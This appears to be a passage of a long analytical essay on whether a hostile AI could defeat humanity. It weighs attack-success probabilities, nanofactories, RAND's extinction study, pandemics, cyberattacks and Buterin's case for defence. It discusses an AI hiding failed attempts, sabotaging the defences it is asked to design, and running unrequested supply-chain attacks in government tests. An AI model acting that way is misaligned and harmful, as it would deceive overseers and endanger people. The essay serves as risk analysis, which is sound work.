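With 20 steps and $p$ at 90%, the AI succeeds 12% of the time if every failure is fatal, 34% if half of them are, and 80% if only one in ten is. If every failure is fatal, better foresight that raises $p$ to 95% increases the AI's chance of success only to 36%. So an attacker that can hide nine in ten of its mistakes is more likely to succeed than one that makes half as many but can't hide any.

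The 73% figure has the opposite fault, because it assumes that the tenth plan is as likely to work as the first. After one visible attack, people would shut down suspect systems and guard whatever the attacker had used. If each failure halved the next plan's chance, the chance that at least one of the ten would work would be about 22%. If the first failure alerted people enough to defeat every later plan, that chance would stay at 12%.

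The AI could launch all ten plans at once, so that none of them warned people about the others. But it would have designed them all with the same understanding of the world. If it was wrong about how governments respond to an emergency, for example, several plans might fail for the same reason. An attacker that needs to win in one move has to succeed on its first critical try, much as its developers do.

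### Mathematics, laboratories and open-ended research

Recent results in mathematics give some idea of how far AI can get by thought alone. Mathematics is the most favourable case because it needs no laboratory. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. Epoch had corrected the set in the meantime and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is still very large.

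On 6 October 2026, OpenAI went beyond set problems and published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check is very strong, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to read them.

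Evidence from laboratory science is weaker. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is true, the discovery is a poor example of an AI reasoning its way to new biology, because people had already spent years on the experiments. The dispute is also about who deserves credit, which a computer cannot check.

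Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the papers had a similar outcome. There were only two cases, the judges had already answered the questions themselves, and companies have since released stronger models. But AI research experiments run on computers, so slow laboratory work can't explain the rejections.

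An AI planning to defeat humanity could rehearse a break-in on a copy of the target's software and learn within seconds whether it had worked. But it would have no copy of eight billion immune systems, or of a government in an emergency, and might not learn how either would respond until the attack had begun.

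## Could self-replicating nanomachines do it?

The fastest takeover stories rely on molecular nanotechnology because it would let an AI stop depending on human industry within days or weeks. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made a technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a process called mechanosynthesis. A machine that repeated this process could in principle build a solid object with each atom in a planned position.

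The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the hoped-for result, a factory that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity, cooling and a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas to make products out of "diamondoid". Chemists use that word for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but the Collaboration uses it for almost any stiff, strongly bonded solid, including carbon nanotubes and even sapphire, which contains no carbon.

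A single machine that places atoms one by one is far too slow to make anything useful. A gram of carbon contains about $5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, so at a million atoms a second it would take about 1.6 billion years to build. Self-replication would solve this problem. If a machine of mass $m$ copies itself and every copy does the same, the total mass after $n$ doublings is

$$M_n = 2^n m$$

If one machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, roughly as much as a bacterium, 50 doublings would produce about a kilogram of machines and 90 would produce more than a billion tonnes. At one doubling a day, 90 doublings take about three months. A single success could therefore be enough, because once one machine can copy itself, nobody has to build the others.

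The formula holds only if supplies are unlimited. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes in a rich broth, so in theory one cell could produce a billion tonnes of bacteria in 30 hours. In practice, the bacteria run out of food first. A nanomachine would also need raw materials, energy and a way to get rid of its heat.

### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known critic of the proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine would have to control every atom near a reaction, and that there isn't room for all the manipulators this would require. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would cling to the manipulator instead of coming off in the right place. *Chemical & Engineering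 News* published an exchange of letters between Smalley and Eric Drexler in December 2003.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) make precise bonds without them. Smalley then asked whether Drexler's machines would contain something like enzymes. If so, he argued, they would presumably need water and couldn't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use no enzymes and would instead hold molecules in position mechanically. Unwanted reactions would be rare, he said, because reactive molecules would meet only where the machine brought them together.

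Smalley wasn't persuaded. He argued that many atoms have to move in the right way during a reaction, so pushing two molecules together along a few directions won't reliably give the product you want.

Drexler's supporters complain that Smalley invented an unworkable design and then refuted it. That is a fair reply to the argument about fingers. But Smalley's last objection applies to mechanosynthesis itself, and in 2003 there were too few experiments to settle it.

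### What the diamond researchers achieved

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated how far this research had got. titotal first looked up "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for the machines in *AGI Ruin*. Google Scholar had no match for the phrase, and the earliest use titotal could find anywhere online was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. titotal thinks he probably coined it to make the machines more vivid, and warns that people who look it up will conclude that he is making things up.

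Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria. That term isn't much better, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the strong kind in which atoms share electrons. His underlying point is more reasonable. A protein is a covalent chain, but its folded shape depends mostly on much weaker forces, and a material breaks at its weakest points.

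The research programme behind the phrase began in 2000, when Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started what became the Nanofactory Collaboration. According to titotal, the collaboration planned four stages: placing atoms on diamond, assembling complex structures under computer control, running many assembly lines in parallel, and building a nanofactory. It expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

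That timetable assumed funding of $1–5 million a year. The Nanofactory Collaboration puts the value of donated time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, just under $4 million in total. So the missed deadlines are only weak evidence that the task is impossible. But other enthusiasts were also far too optimistic. titotal quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

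Nearly all of the Collaboration's papers were theoretical. By 2007 its researchers had computed 65 reaction sequences using nine tools. titotal explains one representative paper, about a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. Friction can't hold an object this small, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with the atoms. It then bonds them to the surface and pulls away, breaking its own bond with them.

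In calculations using an approximation to quantum mechanics, the tool was stable by itself. But two tools that met could fuse, or one could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off the other, so a factory would have to keep them apart. Attaching the carbon to the surface was easy because it lowered the energy by about 3 electronvolts. Removing the tool took about 5 electronvolts, close to the energy of a strong chemical bond, and the energy was lower if the carbon came away with the tool than if it stayed on the surface. In simulations, a tool with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found surprising.

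Only one group in the Collaboration did experiments. Its leader, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, had criticised the idea in a 2004 debate, but he approved of Freitas's attempts to test it. He told titotal that his group began the project in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond. It got only a few microscope images, which were too blurred to show whether an atom had been placed on the surface.

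Diamond made the work difficult. A researcher working on silicon can often repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so Moriarty's group had to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also harder to prepare. The group changed to silicon and made an atomic switch that it could flip by mechanical force, but never placed carbon on diamond. titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead".

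### Carbon on silicon in 2026

The work had continued inside a company. According to a biography in the announcement for *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the researcher Damian Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 with two leading proponents of diamondoid nanotechnology, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017. Allis, Freitas and Merkle co-wrote two papers that CBN Nano Technologies, which the banknote company funds, released in mid-2026.

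The first, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. Each pair arrived on its own molecule, which the researchers had made by ordinary chemistry. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or about −269 °C. Their largest pattern contained nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also attached one pair to another to make a chain of four atoms.

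The results partly answer Smalley's last objection. With no enzyme and no liquid, the researchers pushed a molecule against a surface along one direction and usually got the bond they wanted. But success depended heavily on how the surface was prepared. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) transferred carbon to bare silicon in only 54% of attempts, and they could rarely target more than about five steps in a row. When Cowie and colleagues first prepared the exact site on a hydrogen-coated surface, their success rate for the first pair was 93%.

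The success rate also depends on the tool. Blue and colleagues redesigned their tool to remove silicon atoms instead of adding carbon, and it worked in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin.

These success rates are still far too low for a complex machine. Cowie and colleagues built an eight-atom pattern in four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all four is

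$$0.93 \times 0.97 \times 0.92 \times 0.84 \approx 0.70$$

The Nanofactory Collaboration says that a complex medical robot a thousandth of a millimetre across would contain many billions of atoms. A factory would need an error rate below one in a billion to have an even chance of completing a billion consecutive steps without a mistake. A practical factory could tolerate more errors if it tested parts and threw away the bad ones, or if it repaired mistakes. Blue and colleagues repaired one mistake by removing a stray silicon atom, but finding and fixing errors among billions of atoms is a much bigger task.

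Both papers are preprints by people with ties to the company, and Blue and colleagues say it keeps the underlying data private as intellectual property. If the results hold up, the first of the Collaboration's four stages has begun on silicon, though not on diamond. The equipment is a laboratory microscope that people supply with molecules, and it makes none of its own parts.

### How much could AI speed this up?

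In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. The 2026 results might justify a somewhat shorter guess. For an AI planning a takeover, though, how much it could speed up the research matters more.

titotal expected modest gains over the next decade, assuming no explosive self-improvement. Faster software would let researchers simulate more materials, and AI could help to position atoms, classify images and recondition microscope tips. But people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment had failed. Even good quantum simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Biological machines might provide better tools, as Drexler originally hoped, but titotal doubts that they would solve the chemical problems of building with a different material.

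titotal gives no figure for the speed-up from AI, but a rough calculation shows how large it would have to be. Research that went ten times as fast would turn 60 years into six. To finish in one year, it would have to go 60 times as fast, and the week in Yudkowsky's 2008 story would require a factor of about 3,000. These are minimum figures if titotal's estimate is right, because 60 years was a lower bound.

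Kokotajlo replied that the rate of human research is the wrong place to start. He expected an attacker to have something like a million superintelligences, and asked whether they could develop the technology in a few years. He "wildly" guessed a 50% chance that some very powerful nanofactory will appear, but only 5% that it will be made of diamondoid, because many other materials might be good enough. He admitted that he had made the number up, and said titotal seemed to be doing the same.

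They disagree less about physics than these figures suggest. Both put the chance at about 95% that some material would allow self-replicating machines more impressive than natural microbes, though titotal adds that nobody knows how much more impressive. They differ more on whether a diamondoid nanofactory is possible even in principle, which titotal gives at most a 10% chance and Kokotajlo gives 80%. Their main dispute is about the conditions in which the AI would work. titotal doubts that a million superintelligences would cooperate, and thinks an AI working in secret would have to either work at the pace of human laboratory staff or get people to build it an automated laboratory.

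Kokotajlo says he never assumed secrecy. He imagines superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants", who could build a specialised laboratory within a couple of years. titotal answers that some of those people would tell outsiders. Even if nobody talked, an AI that commands a nation has already won much of the struggle. Nanotechnology might then help it finish a takeover or make one permanent, but it wouldn't explain how the AI won without visible earlier steps. Kokotajlo says that if the technology took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways to take over.

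### Heat, water and vacuum

Some critics think a self-replicating machine could never do much better than living things. They argue mainly against "grey goo", a popular name for tiny machines that copy themselves in the open until they have consumed everything around them.

One problem for self-replicating nanomachines is finding enough material. A shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, even though they need very little of it, so a machine made mostly of metal would run out much sooner. Tiny metal parts would also corrode quickly in air or water. Carbon is easier to find, but a machine would need energy to extract it from carbon dioxide and turn it into something reactive enough to build with.

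A 3D printer melts plastic at its nozzle and lets it harden a few millimetres away. A microscopic machine couldn't do this because heat spreads too quickly for it to keep one part very hot and the next part cool. Heat also makes molecules shake. The average thermal energy at room temperature is about 75 times that at the 4 kelvin used for the carbon patterns, so an arm would need to be very stiff to hold an atom in the right place, and diamond is attractive mainly because it is stiff.

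But the reactive carbon needed to build diamond would attack water, air and most biological molecules, so the process needs a high vacuum or an equally inert environment. The critics argue that a cell-sized machine couldn't maintain a vacuum while taking in raw materials, because gas would leak in and pumping it out would take too much energy. If the machine were full of water instead, it would have to use gentler chemistry, probably with flexible molecules much like enzymes, and would start to resemble an ordinary cell. A diamond shell would also be hard to open or take apart when the machine needed to divide or repair itself.

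Living cells show that machines this small can copy themselves, and this is the standard argument that self-replicating nanomachines are possible. But bacteria have existed for billions of years without killing everyone. For an AI to defeat humanity with nanomachines, they would have to do something that natural cells can't, and the existence of cells doesn't prove that they could.

Yudkowsky offers a reason to expect better designs than evolution's. Evolution changes organisms by small steps, each of which usually has to be useful or at least harmless, so it has trouble with inventions that need several new parts at once. A freely rotating wheel, for example, is useless without a bearing, and Yudkowsky says he knows of only three cases in which evolution produced such a wheel. An engineer can design both parts together. This is a good reason to think that evolution has missed some useful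 machines, but it doesn't show which ones would work. A new design would also lack the more than three billion years of real-world testing that evolution's designs have had.

Other defenders say the critics consider one change at a time. A designer could change the power supply, the material and the layout together, or combine engineered cells for growth with rigid machines for special jobs. Nobody has shown that such a combination would work, but the objections don't rule it out.

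The objections are weakest against the nanofactory the Collaboration describes. A desktop factory could have a large sealed vacuum chamber, an external power supply and a cooling system, so it wouldn't need to solve these problems inside something the size of a cell. In 2003 Drexler told Smalley that his factories would contain no swarms of roaming replicators. But a factory that needs a building and a power supply is easier to find and switch off than machines that drift through the air. If the factory produced small devices that couldn't copy themselves, it would have to make and distribute all of them.

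### What does a failed example prove?

titotal's investigation started an argument about how much a bad example should count. One side says that if Yudkowsky's favourite way for an AI to kill everyone turns out not to work, people should be less confident that an AI could kill everyone. The other side says that the general claim never depended on nanotechnology, so its failure changes almost nothing. titotal replied that the post was an investigation of one proposed method, not a refutation of AI risk as a whole.

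Probability theory can show when each side is right. Let $G$ be the general claim that some route works, and let $F$ be the claim that the favourite route works. If $F$ is true, $G$ must be true as well. After learning only that $F$ is false, we should believe $G$ with probability

$$P(G \mid \text{not } F) = \frac{P(G)-P(F)}{1-P(F)}$$

Kokotajlo's guesses were 50% for a powerful nanofactory of some kind and 5% for one made of diamondoid. Proof that the diamondoid version is impossible should lower his 50% to about 47%. Someone who started with the same 50% but gave the diamondoid version 40% should drop to about 17%. Such a proof would therefore weaken the general claim, but the effect can be very small.

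The formula leaves out anything else we learn from the failure. If the obstacle also affects other routes, confidence should fall further. The need for slow experiments, for example, would delay almost any new weapon. The difficulty of repairing microscope tips on diamond doesn't affect other routes, and the carbon patterns of 2026 suggest that researchers could avoid it by using silicon. We should also consider Yudkowsky's judgement in choosing the example. If he picked nanotechnology as the clearest case he could find, and it fails for reasons a specialist could have told him, his confidence that other routes exist deserves less weight.

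Defenders such as Kokotajlo reply that a person in the nineteenth century could have predicted aeroplanes without knowing how to build one. He is right that a general forecast can survive mistakes about the details. But people then knew flight was possible because they had seen birds fly. A forecast about an AI attack needs similar support, such as evidence of what AI systems can already do or a weapon that we know works. Without it, refuting the nanomachine example removes most of the argument.

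Nobody has refuted nanotechnology in general. There is strong evidence that nobody can build self-replicating nanomachines today, fairly strong evidence that an AI couldn't do so in a week without unusual luck, and weak evidence about what superintelligences could achieve in a decade. These doubts matter most for scenarios in which an AI replaces human industry within days.

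## Could disease, nuclear war or cyberattack do it, and could the AI outlast its victims?

Without nanomachines, an AI would have to attack with weapons people already know can kill on a large scale. Even an attack that killed 99.9% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would leave about 8 million alive, by some estimates as many as lived on Earth before farming.

Whether humanity would then have been defeated depends on what counts as defeat. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to find and kill those 8 million. Civilisation could collapse long before that, because most of the people who know how to run refineries, hospitals and chip factories would be dead, though the survivors' descendants might recover. To disempower humanity, an AI might not have to kill many people, provided it could make the rest stop resisting.

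### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank known for its work on Cold War nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted the AI as successful only if every human died.

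They chose nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change because people commonly see these as existential threats. For each, they worked out what an AI would have to do and what obstacles it would face.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the routes they considered. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might trick leaders into launching, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, Vermeer expects some people to survive. Humans are too numerous and too spread out to target directly. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

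Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agreed in a panel discussion that The Debrief covered, but added that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to. Building one would take a very large weapons programme, so it doesn't help an AI trying to strike without warning.

The finding on disease is less clear. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report is more cautious. Its team couldn't determine whether their scenario was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. He thinks lethality close to 100% is probably achievable, and that the main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves.

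A simple formula shows why isolation matters so much. Let $N$ be the population, $r$ the share of people whom the disease reaches, and $\ell$ the share of those people whom it kills. The number of survivors is

$$N(1 - r\ell)$$

If the disease reaches everyone and kills 99.99% of them, about 820,000 people survive. If it kills everyone it reaches but misses one person in a thousand, 8.2 million survive. Making the disease deadlier can't reduce that number, so the AI would need some other way to kill people on remote islands, in bunkers and on ships.

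The clearest route to extinction that RAND found was heating the planet with industrial gases, which few takeover stories use. Carbon dioxide wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could leave humans nowhere to live. RAND's researchers call this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their own hypothesis, though they couldn't say what AI would contribute to it.

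Such a plan would make a poor surprise attack. To produce 300 million tonnes over ten years, an AI would have to hide 30 million tonnes of output a year from inspectors and from scientists who measure the atmosphere. The planet would then take time to heat up, and people could respond.

From these cases, Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. It would need the fourth because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. Vermeer says an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

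The researchers also considered combined attacks, which would require less of each weapon. They noted that a small surviving population could die out in the next natural disaster even if the AI never found it.

### Control takes fewer deaths than extinction

RAND set a very demanding standard, and its critics think it asked the wrong question. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. An AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period.

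The bombing of Rotterdam killed about 0.013% of the Dutch population. The same share of the world today would be about a million people. But defeating the Netherlands took much more than those deaths. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and fought them for five days, could credibly threaten to bomb other cities, and could occupy the country afterwards. An AI that released a disease but had no soldiers, robots or human allies couldn't occupy anything, and people can't surrender to an attacker they haven't identified.

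RAND's results are good evidence that extinction is hard to cause in a single strike, but weak evidence about whether an AI could take control. A state that had lost a tenth of its population might accept almost any terms from whoever could restore the power supply.

The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence wouldn't have to choose from RAND's three methods. A reader replied that the critics should then describe a fourth. RAND can't rule out methods nobody has thought of, but it examined weapons whose effects people understand and found them less final than many takeover stories assume.

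### Buterin's case for defence

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI's diseases silently infect almost everyone, then kill most of them within hours. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is much less certain to work than the story suggests. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts the story's timetable for the sake of argument, but objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are today, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He says that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit some sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

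His defences against airborne disease are mostly extensions of existing technology. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together these give

$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

Buterin puts the combined reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says it would stop every airborne disease that exists now. His claim holds only towards the top of that range. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. When nobody is immune, this average is called the basic reproduction number, and common estimates for the most contagious diseases known run from about 12 to 18. A twentyfold reduction would bring that down to between 0.6 and 0.9, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease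 would still spread.

The number of places that have the defences matters even more. If they covered only half of the settings in which people infect one another, a reproduction number of 18 would fall to about 9.5 instead of 1. An engineered disease could also be more contagious than any natural one. But the plot in *AI 2027* also requires the disease to spread unnoticed. Buterin expects laboratories to monitor the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences, which could expose an outbreak even if nobody had symptoms.

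He thinks a biological war would still be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't claim that humans would win it. But he hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position. An AI that gets 95% of what it wants by keeping the peace should not launch an attack with a 90% chance of success if failure would leave it with nothing.

Deterrence works only if a failed attack would leave the AI worse off. One reader, replying to Buterin, doubts that a few well-protected survivors would matter, since to fight back they would have to build an economy that rivals the AI's. An attack that killed 95% of people might therefore be a complete success for the AI, even if Buterin might count it as a partial failure.

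Buterin says his defences also depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and they must not all answer to the attacker. The attacker must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences. Many pessimists assume that the last two conditions can't be met. Buterin doesn't, partly because he thinks people could have their own AI systems, running on their own devices, to warn them when a more powerful system is manipulating them. He says that if everything important happens within a few years, it might be enough for politicians, officials and a few company employees to have such help.

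### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly superintelligence could defeat any particular attack, given time to prepare. But he objects that nobody in the AI 2027 scenario has a friendly superintelligence. The leading companies have raced each other, their AIs are secretly hostile, and smaller rivals have merged with them or gone out of business. An AI on your phone can help defend you only if somebody has worked out how to make it loyal.

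In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that if the best AIs all belong to one coalition, people will ask that coalition to design the defences. The coalition could then fail to invent the device that would have stopped it, or produce one that didn't work.

Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff speeds, replies that this could give the AI away. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts write their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Davidson admits that companies probably wouldn't do this much. Kokotajlo, who is more pessimistic, expects the AI to fund plenty of impressive defence projects while neglecting the few that matter, and he doubts that worried employees could persuade their colleagues that the neglect showed bad intentions.

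They also disagree about how long a lead the attacker would need. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks a six-month gap could be tolerable, because installing broad physical infrastructure takes years and so would taking over the world. If the race stayed as close as it was up to mid-2026, it would probably meet Kokotajlo's three-month condition. But he adds that one of the close competitors must have a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

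Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether people would use the time they had. He asks why nobody built an AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared, and where that AI is now. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects defences to arrive automatically, but a weaker one of Buterin, who describes a programme that governments would have to choose and pay for.

Even good defences against disease might not save a government from a stronger army. In Kokotajlo's example, France protects its power grid and networks from a superintelligence but then faces the robots and drones of the United States and China, which the AI controls. He accepts that *AI 2027* is probably too tidy and that a real takeover might look more like a messy war. Humans could still lose such a war, even if Buterin's defences had prevented a sudden, clean victory.

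Buterin seems right that a biological strike wouldn't be certain to succeed in a world with several independent centres of power, but his critics seem right that *AI 2027* doesn't describe such a world. Buterin himself says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

### Mirror life

Buterin excludes mirror life from his arguments about disease. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms.

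In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could escape many of the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and that the harm could be widespread and irreversible (*Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues, 2024). They thought that creating such bacteria would probably take at least another decade, which they argued left time to prevent the danger. They recommended that researchers not try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. Later discussion has turned to which earlier steps in the research should also be off limits, since some have medical uses.

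Mirror life would harm living things and not computers, an advantage for an AI attacker that most disasters lack. But creating it would take years of laboratory work that nobody has done. If AI made biology ten times as fast, as Dario Amodei expects, a decade of work would still take about a year, and the researchers doing it would know what they were making. The damage would also spread through ecosystems only as fast as living organisms do. Mirror life therefore weakens the argument that no biological disaster could threaten everyone, but it gives little support to the idea of a sudden strike.

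### What current AI can do in biology

Most evidence about AI and biological weapons concerns people using AI rather than an AI acting alone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon from those in which they lose control of it. The evidence is still relevant to loss of control, because an AI without robots would need people to do its laboratory work.

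The best experiment so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. These are roughly four people and five, so the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish.

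The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis of the combined results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

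The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best. Its participants were novices, so it didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, or a system that could hire several of them. It does show that good answers from an AI don't automatically lead to working experiments, which matters for any AI that has to direct people to do the physical work.

Developers' own assessments of newer models are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

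These two findings are compatible, since a model could save an expert group a great deal of time without enabling it to create something new. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a company partly decides for itself where to set a threshold. Helping a capable group make a weapon also falls far short of meeting RAND's conditions for extinction. The group would still have to produce and spread the weapon, and somebody would have to reach the people who had isolated themselves.

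### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Evidence on cyberattacks has changed faster. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts at a meeting in January broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and governments still relied on established techniques because those worked. The experts expected AI to help defenders find and fix software flaws, but also help attackers deceive people.

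By September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had much stronger results. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, as The Next Web described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed such an attack on simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

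AI agents have also broken into real organisations this year, so the January description of AI's role as incremental now looks dated. But the 29% success rate against simulated targets doesn't establish the rate against real ones, where defenders may notice and respond. The released version of the model also has safeguards that the Institute's version lacked. Even a successful supply-chain attack would fall far short of disabling the armies and power systems of every major country at once.

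Buterin expects cybersecurity to favour defenders in the end. If powerful tools for finding flaws are widely available, developers can run them on their own software before releasing it. Some flaws would remain, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a program to do, and because developers won't spend much on software that doesn't matter. He argues that neither reason applies to the systems that keep us alive. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI can't write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence may be less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes.

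That is a good argument about where cybersecurity might end up, but an attacker would strike before then. Power companies and hospitals often run old software for years after a fix is available. If the leading AI found thousands of flaws this month and everyone else needed a year to fix them, defenders' eventual advantage would come too late.

A cyberattack would be more useful for stealing money, files and computing power than for killing people. An AI could cause many deaths by shutting down electricity and water, but it would also cut off its own power.

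### Power, chips and repairs

Without the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's stories, an AI depends on many people to mine fuel, repair power lines, replace cooling pumps and make chips. According to RAND, if enough people died, the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down".

Steven Byrnes, who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence, thinks an AI could survive without humans even if it had no nanotechnology. In an online exchange with a critic of fast takeover stories, he imagines that every human dies at once. One AI remains, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. It collects more chips and panels from empty buildings, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. The robots build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another. Solar panels can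 work for 30 years and chips for decades, so Byrnes sees no reason for the AI to break down within months.

The critic had argued that power grids would fail within days and that the machines would fail soon after. The critic guessed that an AI that had to rebuild its industry from scratch might need 300 to 3,000 years to produce robots in large numbers. But the critic had missed that Byrnes's AI didn't use the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild its supply chains, though "painfully and slowly".

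The strength of Byrnes's example depends on how much hardware an AI needs. A home's solar panels supply about one kilowatt on average over a year, which, with batteries for the night, is roughly enough to run one of today's most powerful AI chips. A 100-megawatt data centre would need the panels from about 100,000 homes. Byrnes expects future AI to need far less computing power than today's, so an AI that runs on home solar panels may turn out to be realistic. If he is wrong, the AI would lose most of its intelligence when the grid went down.

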